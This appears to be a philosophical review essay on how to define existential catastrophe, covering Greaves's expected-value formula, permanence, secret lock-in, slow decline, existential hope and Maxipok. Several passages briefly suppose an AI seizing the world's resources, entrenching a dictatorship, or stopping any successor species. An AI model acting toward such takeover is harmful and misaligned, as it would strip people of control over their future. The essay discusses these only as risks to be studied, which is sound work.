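A catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential may not be visible when it happens. Ord dates it to the moment when the loss becomes unavoidable. If emissions this century made a later climate disaster certain, the existential catastrophe would happen this century, even if most of the deaths came later. His estimates for the next hundred years are therefore estimates of the chance that such a loss becomes unavoidable in that time. Aird adds that there may be no event that looks like a catastrophe, because humanity could lose its potential slowly or without anyone noticing.

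Requiring permanence also excludes some terrible events. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, during this century, creates an astronomical number of people whose lives consist entirely of torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as human extinction would. It would then be an existential catastrophe on a definition that considers only the size of the loss, but not on one that requires the loss to last.

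The torture can never be undone, however, so in one sense the loss is permanent. Anyone who measures the value of the whole future from the 2020s will always find that the sadist destroyed a large part of it. Greaves instead measures the future again from each later date, and concludes that the loss is not permanent because nothing is missing from 2200 onwards.

She includes permanence in her preferred definition mainly to focus attention. Her case is unrealistic, and the dangers people actually worry about would make the whole future worse. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but it doesn't make the sadist's work less bad, and people mainly concerned with suffering may not want a definition that excludes it.

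Torres thinks that "permanent" is too strong for a different reason. Civilisation could lie in ruins for millions or even billions of years and then recover, and strictly speaking the damage wouldn't have been permanent. How bad this would be for humanity's potential depends on how long humanity could last. On Earth alone, a billion-year dark age would probably take up all the habitable time left. If humanity could instead last a trillion years among the stars, the same dark age, though longer than animals have existed, would take up only 0.1% of the time available, and most of humanity's potential would survive.

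The possibility of recovery causes problems on shorter timescales too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a regime that takes over and leaves humanity a slight hope of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons as other existential catastrophes. But if it counts as one and humanity later escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe would then depend on whether a rebellion happened to succeed centuries later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as all or nothing, when an event can take away most of it and leave some.

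## Existential risk as a loss of expected value

An event could take away most of humanity's prospects but not all of them, and a definition that allows for degrees of loss should handle such a case better than one based on whether potential survives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore proposed counting an event as an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

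Greaves thinks something very close to this might be the best definition. But the short version doesn't specify what the fraction is a fraction of, whose probabilities to use, or how an event can "cause" a change in an average over possible futures.

### The formula

Greaves first adds the words "of the future of humanity". Without them, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording, taken literally, could exclude human extinction. Suppose a distant alien civilisation will enjoy 1,000 units of well-being whatever happens on Earth, and humanity's future is worth 70 units. Human extinction would then destroy only 70 of the 1,070 units, or less than 7%.

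Greaves avoids this by defining the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition counts humans' effects on animals but not the aliens' happiness, which would exist either way. Since the value is a difference between two outcomes, it doesn't depend on where anyone puts zero on the scale.

In her formula, an event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

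> E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

- V is the value of each way the world could go.
- p is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator should give those possibilities at a particular time, so E[V, p] is the expected value as things stand.
- p_C is the same set of probabilities adjusted by supposing that C happens, which makes the left-hand side the expected loss from C.
- X is humanity's immediate, painless extinction, and p_X is the set of probabilities adjusted for that. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction.
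- α is a large fraction below 1.

So C has to cost more than a fraction α of what painless extinction would cost. If the future is worth 70 in expectation, extinction is worth 0 and α is 50%, any event that costs more than 35 qualifies. (All this assumes that extinction would be a loss.)

Greaves says that α could be 90% but that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague in the same way. But the choice matters a lot, since losing two thirds of the expected value is enough if α is 50% but falls well short if it is 90%.

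Some people clearly mean a loss of much more than half of the future's value. *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an existential catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would. A commenter on the post counts the permanent loss of more than 90% of the future's value as existential. If the threshold were 50%, an event could qualify while leaving humanity with almost half of an astronomically good future, which few people would call roughly as bad as extinction.

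### Value actually lost

A simpler definition would leave out expectations and count any event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves calls this reasonable, although it differs from other writers' definitions.

Its main drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe had happened. If a new world dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling soon, there is a 1% chance that its takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe. People could still talk about existential *risk* in the usual way, since a 99% chance of such a catastrophe is an excellent reason to prevent the takeover.

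The definition also covers some innocent acts. Greaves imagines helping somebody cross the road. Even trivial acts can affect which people later come into existence, for instance by changing when their parents meet. If this one leads, through a long chain of such accidents, to a permanent global dictatorship a century later, then it was an existential catastrophe under this definition.

Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but thinks it might be right. It wouldn't follow that anyone should have spent money to prevent the good deed, because as far as anyone could tell at the time, refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

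One way to exclude the road crossing is to count only harm that is part of the event itself. The deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami, whereas the harm from the road crossing, a dictatorship, comes later. But this rule would also exclude the central cases, because most of the loss from early extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes in the ages after the event.

Another way is to require that the chain from the event to the loss be predictable, or at least robust to small changes in the starting conditions. Greaves points out that this requirement is already close to a definition in terms of expected value. Helping someone across the road doesn't lower the expected value of the future, because it gives nobody a reason to expect a worse future.

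Someone deciding what to prevent can rely only on expected losses, although a historian writing in the year 3000 might well prefer the definition based on the value actually lost.

### The escape hatch in numbers

Greaves's dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape is easy to classify once we assign values to the outcomes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and humanity's future has an expected value of 70 before the takeover. Suppose also that the dictatorship is worth 2 if it lasts, and that escape would bring the expected value back to 70. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 70 = 2.68. The takeover has destroyed 96% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%.

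If the regime later finds and destroys the last resistance cell, the 1% chance of escape disappears. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe, because each event destroys most of the expected value that existed before it. With these numbers, though, the second event only reduces expected value from 2.68 to 2, a loss of 25%. It would destroy most of the expected value only if the chance of escape had added more than life under the regime was worth.

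| Value of the dictatorship if it lasts | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost in the takeover | Share of the rest lost when hope ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.68 | 96% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 99% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 99% | 93% |

The end of hope counts as a second catastrophe in the lower two rows if α is 50%, but only in the bottom row if α is 90%. So two people who agree about everything that happened could still count different numbers of existential catastrophes, because they disagree about α or about how bad life under the regime is.

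Even in the bottom row, the end of hope destroys only about 0.7 units, while the takeover destroyed more than 69. Both events get the same label because the formula compares each loss with what was left at the time, even though the takeover destroyed about a hundred times as much. That makes some sense for people living under the regime, who can only protect what they still have. But the label is a poor guide for comparing dangers across different periods.

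Under a definition in terms of expected value, a crisis can be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives it. At an α of 50%, for example, the start of a crisis with a 60% chance of ending in extinction would qualify. John F. Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Even if such a war had been certain to end humanity, which is doubtful, the crisis would have removed at most half of the expected value, and the threshold requires a loss of more than half.

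### Whose probabilities

Subjective probabilities, the degrees of belief that somebody actually has, are the most obvious candidates, but they change too easily. Greaves notes that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity's future, but neither is an existential catastrophe.

Evidential probabilities measure how strongly a body of evidence supports each possibility. They are roughly the degrees of belief that the evidence makes rational. They still vary from person to person and from day to day, because the evidence people have varies. Greaves accepts that an event may therefore count as an existential catastrophe relative to one evaluator and not another. She suggests the evaluator could be the speaker, or perhaps humanity as a whole.

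Objective chances, by contrast, don't depend on what anybody knows or believes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say they are thinking of objective probabilities but don't develop an account of them.

Greaves mostly works with evidential probabilities. Comparing them before and after an event can miss an existential catastrophe, or suggest one when only the evidence has changed. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left whose evidence could get worse. If a dictatorship secretly becomes permanent, people may still have good reason to expect its fall. If they later learn the truth, their evidence changes dramatically even though nothing else has happened that day.

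So an evaluator using the formula must *suppose* that the event happens and work out how good the future would then be. The evaluator can do this in more than one way.

### Secret lock-in

Greaves compares them in a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, life becomes grim for nearly everyone, and a resistance movement forms. People reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Greaves then considers the possible event of humanity finding out. Intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover, and finding out would only show people that it was permanent.

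Suppose that, on the evidence available to ordinary people, the regime has a 10% chance of being permanent. If it is permanent, the future is again worth 2; otherwise, the future is worth 70. The expected value before the discovery is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 70 = 63.2.

One way to suppose that an event happens is to condition on it, as people normally do when they learn from evidence. This means ruling out every possibility in which the event doesn't happen and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. Compelling evidence that the regime is permanent would rarely appear if the regime weren't permanent, so conditioning on the appearance of such evidence might raise the probability of permanence to 99%. The expected value then falls from 63.2 to 2.68, a loss of 96%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe.

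Greaves thinks this is tolerable, because it probably wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on suppressing bad news. People can't reduce their chance of getting bad news about the regime without also reducing their chance of getting good news. She would still prefer to say that the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe and isn't one itself.

To get that result she uses counterfactual imaging. Instead of throwing out the possibilities in which the event doesn't happen, imaging moves the probability of each one to whatever *would* have happened if the event had occurred, with the past held fixed. Take a possibility in which the regime is fragile and no evidence of permanence appears. If such evidence had appeared, the regime would still have been fragile, and the evidence would have been misleading. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 63.2, and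 the discovery costs nothing. (If misleading evidence caused the resistance to give up, imaging would include that loss, as it should.)

The distinction comes from decision theory, where Newcomb's problem is the classic example. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box, which holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the fortune is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both. Greaves says only that taking both is "arguably" right, so the case for imaging isn't conclusive here either.

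Imaging solves the problem only if one describes the event carefully, because an evaluator who supposes that an event happens must be certain of it and of anything it logically implies. Greaves first describes the event as humanity's discovering that the lock-in has occurred. But nobody can discover that a regime is permanent unless it is permanent, so supposing this would raise the probability of permanence to 100%, and the discovery would count as a catastrophe after all. Her argument works if the event is finding compelling evidence of the lock-in, since that evidence could be misleading, and she describes the event this way when she applies imaging.

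The takeover has the same problem. Suppose the future was worth 70 beforehand, and that people judged any such regime to have a 10% chance of being permanent. The event lowers the expected value to 63.2, a loss of about 10%, if it is described as "a dictatorship takes over", but to 2, a loss of 97%, if it is described as "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed". Both descriptions are true. The second seems natural to use, but an evaluator who uses it relies on a fact that only the inner circle knew.

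### Old catastrophes and objective chances

Evidential probabilities also create a problem when everyone already knows about the catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship took over in 2010 and people have known since then that it is permanent. In 2023 their evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change any probabilities, and the expected loss is zero. The formula then seems to imply that the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe.

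Greaves replies that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on when we assess it. The takeover was one relative to the probabilities just before it happened, but it isn't one relative to those in 2023. She notes a similar puzzle in philosophy of science, the problem of old evidence. On a Bayesian view, evidence supports a theory when learning it raises the theory's probability, so facts that scientists already know seem unable to support any theory. She expects an adequate answer to that puzzle to work for old catastrophes too.

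The direct reply handles her example but not every similar one. Suppose people in 1900 had good reason to think a new chemical was harmless, and by 2000 everyone knew its release had doomed them. Given the evidence from 1900, the release causes no expected loss, and the evidence from 2000 already includes the release. To call the release an existential catastrophe, someone would have to combine the later knowledge of chemistry with the earlier ignorance of what would happen. That may be possible, but nobody at either date has exactly that evidence.

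Objective chances would avoid both this problem and the one about bad news. With chances, Greaves can compare the expected value at two dates without having to suppose anything. An existential catastrophe has occurred between them if the expected value is lower at the later date by a large enough fraction. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery drops when the regime becomes permanent, and it doesn't drop again when people find out.

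It is difficult to say which chances these are. They can't be the chances in fundamental physics, because the laws might be deterministic. In that case the actual future always had a chance of 1, so expected value never changes and there can be no existential catastrophes. But people also talk sensibly about higher-level chances. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics already determine how it will land, and Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war makes sense in the same way.

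But chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels, so they could give different chances for the same event. Greaves suggests that one level might be the right one, or that an event might be an existential catastrophe relative to some levels and not others. Either idea would need more work. She leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but says that people who worry more about old catastrophes could reasonably use chances instead.

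### Putting "permanent" back

Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures this fraction relative to immediate, painless extinction, uses evidential probabilities, and interprets "brings about" in terms of counterfactual imaging. She accepts that one could also drop "expected" and return to defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost.

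She adds the word "permanent" mainly to exclude short bursts of astronomical suffering, but it brings back an old problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord moved to expected value partly because it is odd to call a loss permanent if humanity later escapes. If "permanent" means that things never in fact recover, a lucky escape would again show that there had been no existential catastrophe. Applying "permanent" to expectations as well avoids this. On the day of the takeover, the prospects for every later period look far worse than they did before, and a successful revolt 300 years later doesn't change what it was reasonable to expect on that day.

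Vasco Grilo, in a forum post on Greaves's paper, welcomes the condition for a different reason. He argues that human extinction would usually be a temporary loss, because another intelligent, sentient species would probably evolve. He supposes that this would take 132 million years on average after a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. On these assumptions, the chance that no such species appears in time is about 0.05%. On his view, extinction would be an existential catastrophe mainly if hostile AI caused it, since the AI would stop any new species from taking control.

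The 132 million years are twice the 66 million years between the dinosaurs' extinction and the present. That gap is a single observation, and people could only have made it on a planet where intelligence evolved, so it can't support an estimate as precise as one in 2,000. Grilo does have a point about the wording, though, because an intelligent species that evolved long after humans would belong to "humanity" in Greaves's broad sense. If she wants to exclude it, she has to say that only humanity's own successors count.

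### Slow decline

Like a threshold for lost potential, a threshold for lost expected value can miss a long series of smaller losses. Suppose humanity suffers a hundred setbacks, each of which destroys 5% of the remaining expected value. The combined loss passes 50% after 14 setbacks and 90% after 45, and about 0.6% of the original expected value is left after all hundred. But no single setback comes close to the threshold, whether α is 50% or 90%.

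Expected value already reflects what people can foresee, which resolves some cases of slow disaster. If the first setback made the other 99 likely, it reduced expected value by much more than 5% and may itself have been the existential catastrophe. If it was clear from the start that all hundred would come, the expected value was tiny all along. The case is harder if each setback could easily have gone the other way, for example if one treaty lapsed by a few votes and an unrelated election went badly ten years later.

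Someone could treat the whole decline as one long event. Greaves says it is natural, though not obligatory, to use "event" more narrowly. She would count the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, but not humanity's failure ever to found one. If any collection of facts can be an event, the definition covers the hundred setbacks, but it may also have to cover every failure by humanity to do something great.

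The version with objective chances does better here because it compares expected value at two dates and doesn't need an event. More than 99% of the expected value has disappeared between the first date and the last, so an existential catastrophe has occurred, even though, like the fall of Rome, it has no precise date.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an AI catastrophe could build up slowly. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until something triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual picture, which she calls decisive, where a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. For example, it might seize the world's resources to make paperclips. She cites Ord's remark that he means a catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event".

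Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a healthier society might have got through. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

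Unlike the hundred setbacks, this case ends with a trigger. Suppose 5% losses gradually reduce the expected value from 70 to 14, and the cyberattack then reduces it to 2. The attack destroys 86% of what was left, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%. But it accounts for only 12 of the 68 units lost, and none of the earlier losses, which took the other 56, counts as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition therefore has a similar flaw to the extinction definition, which they rejected because it attributed to the supervolcano damage that the dictatorship had mostly done already.

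It remains unclear how likely such a collapse is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread fast, but her hypothesis also requires the damage to be permanent, and the pandemic isn't evidence of that. She leaves simulations of the process to future work.

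To deal with accumulating risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look out for risks to the whole system. She wants this alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. People who look only for single events above a threshold would have little reason to set up such a network.

Even a few small losses matter for decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. A 5% loss isn't an existential catastrophe on any sensible threshold, so someone who cared only about minimising existential risk would choose the world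 government and lower the future's expected value. Someone who compared expected values would reject it, and wouldn't need α to do so.

### Existential hope

Expected value can also rise. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event an "existential eucatastrophe" if there is much more expected value after it than before, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" by adding the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe", and used it to describe the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

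In the dictatorship case, the expected value rises from 2.68 back to 70 when people escape. The takeover was still an existential catastrophe, but the escape was an existential eucatastrophe that made up for it. Greaves likes this description because it fits the evidence people had at the time, when avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, and still reflects that things turned out much better than expected.

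Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. The rise of multicellular life and the rise of intelligence may be others, if they weren't inevitable. More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count getting past any "great filter", a step towards advanced life that was very unlikely to succeed. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past case, and mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

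Often, though, working towards a eucatastrophe and working against a catastrophe are the same thing. Greaves describes a simple model in which some development would make the future far better, but even without it the future would be far better than extinction. Suppose the future is worth 100 with the development and 10 without it, and the development has a 50% chance of happening. The expected value is 55, and it would rise or fall by 45, or 82%, depending on whether the development happens. Making the development more likely therefore reduces existential risk (if α is 50%) and also increases existential hope.

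When a civilisation has excellent prospects, failure would destroy most of its expected value, while success would add little. The reverse is true when its prospects are terrible. Suppose success is worth 100 and failure is worth 10. If success has a 95% chance, the expected value is 95.5. Failure would destroy about 90% of that, while success would add less than 5%, which is hardly enough to call a eucatastrophe. If success has only a 5% chance, the expected value is 14.5. Success would then multiply it almost sevenfold, and failure would take away less than a third.

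They can also differ because failure, unlike success, may not be an event. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, nothing goes wrong at any particular moment. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it much clearer to call this a missed eucatastrophe than a catastrophe that lasts for billions of years.

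They also suggest that people already pursue existential hope when they try to make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes. Greaves finds the connection obscure, because if what comes is mostly further danger, preparing for it is just a general way of reducing existential risk. She leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

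## Futures that survive but fall short of the best

Humanity could lose most of its potential in a future where nobody dies early and nobody is miserable. Ord accepts that permanent stagnation of this kind can be an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his argument that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, "something that simply locks in the current state" would qualify. He admits that it may seem strange to call a future catastrophic merely because it is far from the best, but he compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at first, but the decision may permanently damage the child's later life.

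The comparison between an uneducated child and a civilisation that stops growing works best for people who will exist either way. The child grows up into an adult who is worse off, but much of the civilisation's loss consists of people who never live, and on a person-affecting view that part of the loss harms no one.

### A happy civilisation that never leaves Earth

The 10¹⁷ people in Riedener's billion-year future on Earth could all live comfortably and peacefully without anyone ever settling another planet. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, cite Bostrom's estimate that settlers could run about 10³⁸ conscious simulated minds per century if they turned the matter of Earth's supercluster of galaxies into computers. That is a thousand billion billion times the number of people in Riedener's future.

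On the total view, staying on Earth for ever would therefore waste nearly all of humanity's potential value. Even if humanity had only a one-in-a-billion chance of building such a civilisation, losing that chance would destroy almost all of the expected value. The conclusion also holds without simulations. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that filling a galaxy with flourishing lives could be billions of times better than staying in the solar system.

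Someone who thinks that extra happy lives add less and less value could disagree. On that view, a billion good years on Earth might already be close to the best possible future, so humanity would have lost very little.

The wording of the definition matters too, because Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as an event. She doesn't think humanity's failure ever to settle space naturally counts as one, so her definition may not cover it. A permanent ban on leaving Earth would be an event, even if people were just as happy under it.

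### A long delay

Humanity might instead settle space very late. Bostrom described what such delays would lose in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If the universe will stop supporting life at some fixed date, every century of delay means a century less of settled galaxies, or about 10³⁸ fewer minds on his estimate. Even so, *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts, Bostrom argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of settling space sooner.

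A delay means losing a huge number of lives, but only a small fraction of the total. By Ord's figure, the expansion of the universe puts one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so waiting 10 million years would lose about 0.2% of them. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. So a delay isn't an existential catastrophe on any plausible threshold, unless it lasts for billions of years or makes humanity more likely to die out while it waits.

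Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one opposing kind of view, on which value grows faster than the resources people use. It could then be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They find such views very implausible.

Measuring a loss as a fraction of a species' potential can still give odd results. If a species will settle the galaxies, delaying it by a century could prevent far more lives than would ever exist in a billion-year civilisation on Earth. Yet the delay counts as a tiny setback, while extinction next year would count as an existential catastrophe even for a species that would never have left its planet.

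### Limits that people choose

Suppose that after a long and well-informed debate, everyone votes to stop developing new technology. Ord's example of a catastrophic lock-in is an "irrevocable relinquishment" of further technological progress, so the vote would fit his example only if it could not be reversed. If later generations can change their minds, humanity still has its potential, even if no generation ever uses it. Convergence Analysis distinguishes such unused potential from an existential catastrophe.

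A definition based on expected value may not make that distinction. If the first vote makes every later generation very likely to vote the same way, then on the total view it destroys most of the expected value, even though nobody has lost the right to reverse it.

An irrevocable choice also binds people who had no say in it, as the parents' decision binds the child. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". On this view, free, healthy people could cause an existential catastrophe by banning radical enhancement for ever, even if their descendants were happy with the ban.

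But settling space could also be irreversible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. People with such a view would see the settlers as destroying humanity's potential for a desirable future.

Limits can also keep options open. MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicitly temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. Someone could support both without wanting humanity to stay on Earth.

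### Dystopias that people welcome

The EA Forum's topic page on dystopia describes three types of unrecoverable dystopia, the last of the three kinds of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, only some people want the system, while in an undesired dystopia nobody does. The page borrows an example of an undesired dystopia from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

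In a desired dystopia, most people want things to be as they are. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice (the suffering of animals might be one) and a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion. In another, people deliberately replace themselves with machines, not realising that the machines can't feel.

Bostrom describes how the last of these could happen gradually. People hand over more and more work to digital minds, which turn out not to be conscious, or which lose consciousness because minds without it compete more efficiently. The result is a highly complex society with no conscious beings, and so no one whose welfare matters morally, though the machines might still claim that their lives were worth living.

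This is the easiest case to call a catastrophe, because the people who approve were mistaken about the facts and the machines that approve feel nothing. The religious case is harder, because believers might say that the real catastrophe would be for their faith to die out. Ord can object without proving them wrong. He can say that people make moral mistakes, and that a world unable to reconsider its religion could never correct those mistakes.

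According to the EA Forum page, under classical utilitarianism a world where everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might also be a "dystopia", because it could be far less valuable than one designed to produce as much positive experience as possible. This stretches the word a long way, and many people would take the conclusion as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism.

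### The charge of techno-utopianism

Cremer and Kemp object that verdicts like these come from a particular ideal of the future. They call this the techno-utopian approach and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. In their main example, people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They say Bostrom's approach puts this future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. They kept the example when they republished the paper as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*.

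In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres asks why Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy funder of the field, doesn't think climate change is an existential risk, when intuitively it seems to be one if anything is. Under a lost-potential definition, a climate disaster doesn't count if humanity recovers, however many people it kills, but a billion pleasant years on Earth might count.

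Cremer and Kemp are right about how Bostrom classified these futures. In 2013 he judged every outcome against technological maturity, so a permanent plateau below it counts as an existential catastrophe, however pleasant it is. But two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, and his definition that year refers only to "desirable future development". Someone could accept that definition but reject his classes if they think a billion sustainable years on Earth would be about as good as any future.

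Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the moral views behind the approach. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, only some of whom are utilitarians. They concede that an unpopular view can be right, but they worry that a small group will choose which risks everyone else has to run.

Ord would reply that he doesn't say what humanity's potential is. He wants humanity to first reduce existential risk to a low level, and then work out what to do with the future in a patient, collective discussion, which he calls the Long Reflection. A transhumanist and an environmentalist could both support this plan, because each could hope to win the argument later.

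Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord is as neutral as he claims, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* celebrates transhumanist expansion into space. He counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but they say he doesn't explain why a good future needs farming. They would prefer authors to state such values openly, as Bostrom did, so that readers can dispute them. They also object that the definitions don't specify how much potential must be lost or how likely the loss must be, so two researchers applying them couldn't be sure of reaching the same result.

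Their most serious objection is that if people settle what humanity's potential is only after making it safe, it is unclear how they could know beforehand what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp partly accept the obvious reply that an asteroid strike would rule out many plausibly good futures whatever turns out to be valuable, but that reply doesn't cover dystopias. Nobody can tell whether a permanent world religion is a dystopia or a success without making some of the judgements that were supposed to wait for the Long Reflection. Ord could reply that any lock-in before the reflection is bad because it might be a mistake. But preventing a lock-in can also have permanent effects, and somebody would have to decide which of those effects to accept.

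Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. As an easier start on that question, they suggest listing the dystopias that most moral theories would reject. The list would probably include an enforced dystopia but not a comfortable plateau.

### Maxipok

The charge that a billion good years and a nuclear extinction get the same treatment has more force against Maxipok, a decision rule Bostrom proposed. Under Maxipok, people who want to do impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Making an OK outcome better or a catastrophe less bad counts for nothing under the rule.

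MacAskill and Assadi argue against Maxipok in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They first turn it into a precise claim about the decisions that matter most for the far future. In those decisions, any action that does nearly the most good overall must also do close to the most good by reducing existential risk. They then split an action's effect into two parts:

> overall impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

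- P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.
- K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero.
- x is the action, and b is a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money.

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. Maxipok leaves out the other part, the action's trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

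In their Strong World Government case, a regime would end a 1% risk of extinction but make civilisation 5% less valuable, so one part is a gain and the other a loss. Suppose the future is worth 100 if civilisation survives without the government, and there are no other risks. The government's existential impact is then (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, although it lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

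Maxipok would have given the right answer if the risk of extinction had been 10%, because the government would have gained 10 and lost 5. The gain and the loss are equal at a risk of 5%. A person applying Maxipok never makes this comparison, because the rule leaves out how much worse the surviving civilisation would be.

### Would every surviving future be nearly as good?

Maxipok would be safe if no action could have much trajectory impact. This would be true under an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which is that the possible values of humanity's future fall into two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that no action can move a future outside them. The only way to do much good would then be to make the high cluster more likely. Bostrom himself said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

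He also suggested a reason to expect two clusters: many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a society controlled by an immortal dictator might not improve. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded.

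A more economic version of the argument is that selfish desires are easier to satisfy than moral ones. Once people are enormously rich, they have little left to buy for themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would spend almost all their money on it. But some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People might also spend the money they devote to doing good on the wrong things. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to a favourite god.

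Dichotomy could also hold if value had a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would get close to. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. Intuitively, nobody should swap this for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. This intuition suggests that the utopia has a good share of the value of the best possible future.

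They reject this argument partly because it needs a ceiling at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it but high enough that today's world hasn't already done so. Badness also seems to have no limit, even if goodness does, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in value instead of clustering. The worst could be so bad that even a tiny chance of one would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, in which case Maxipok could hardly be right.

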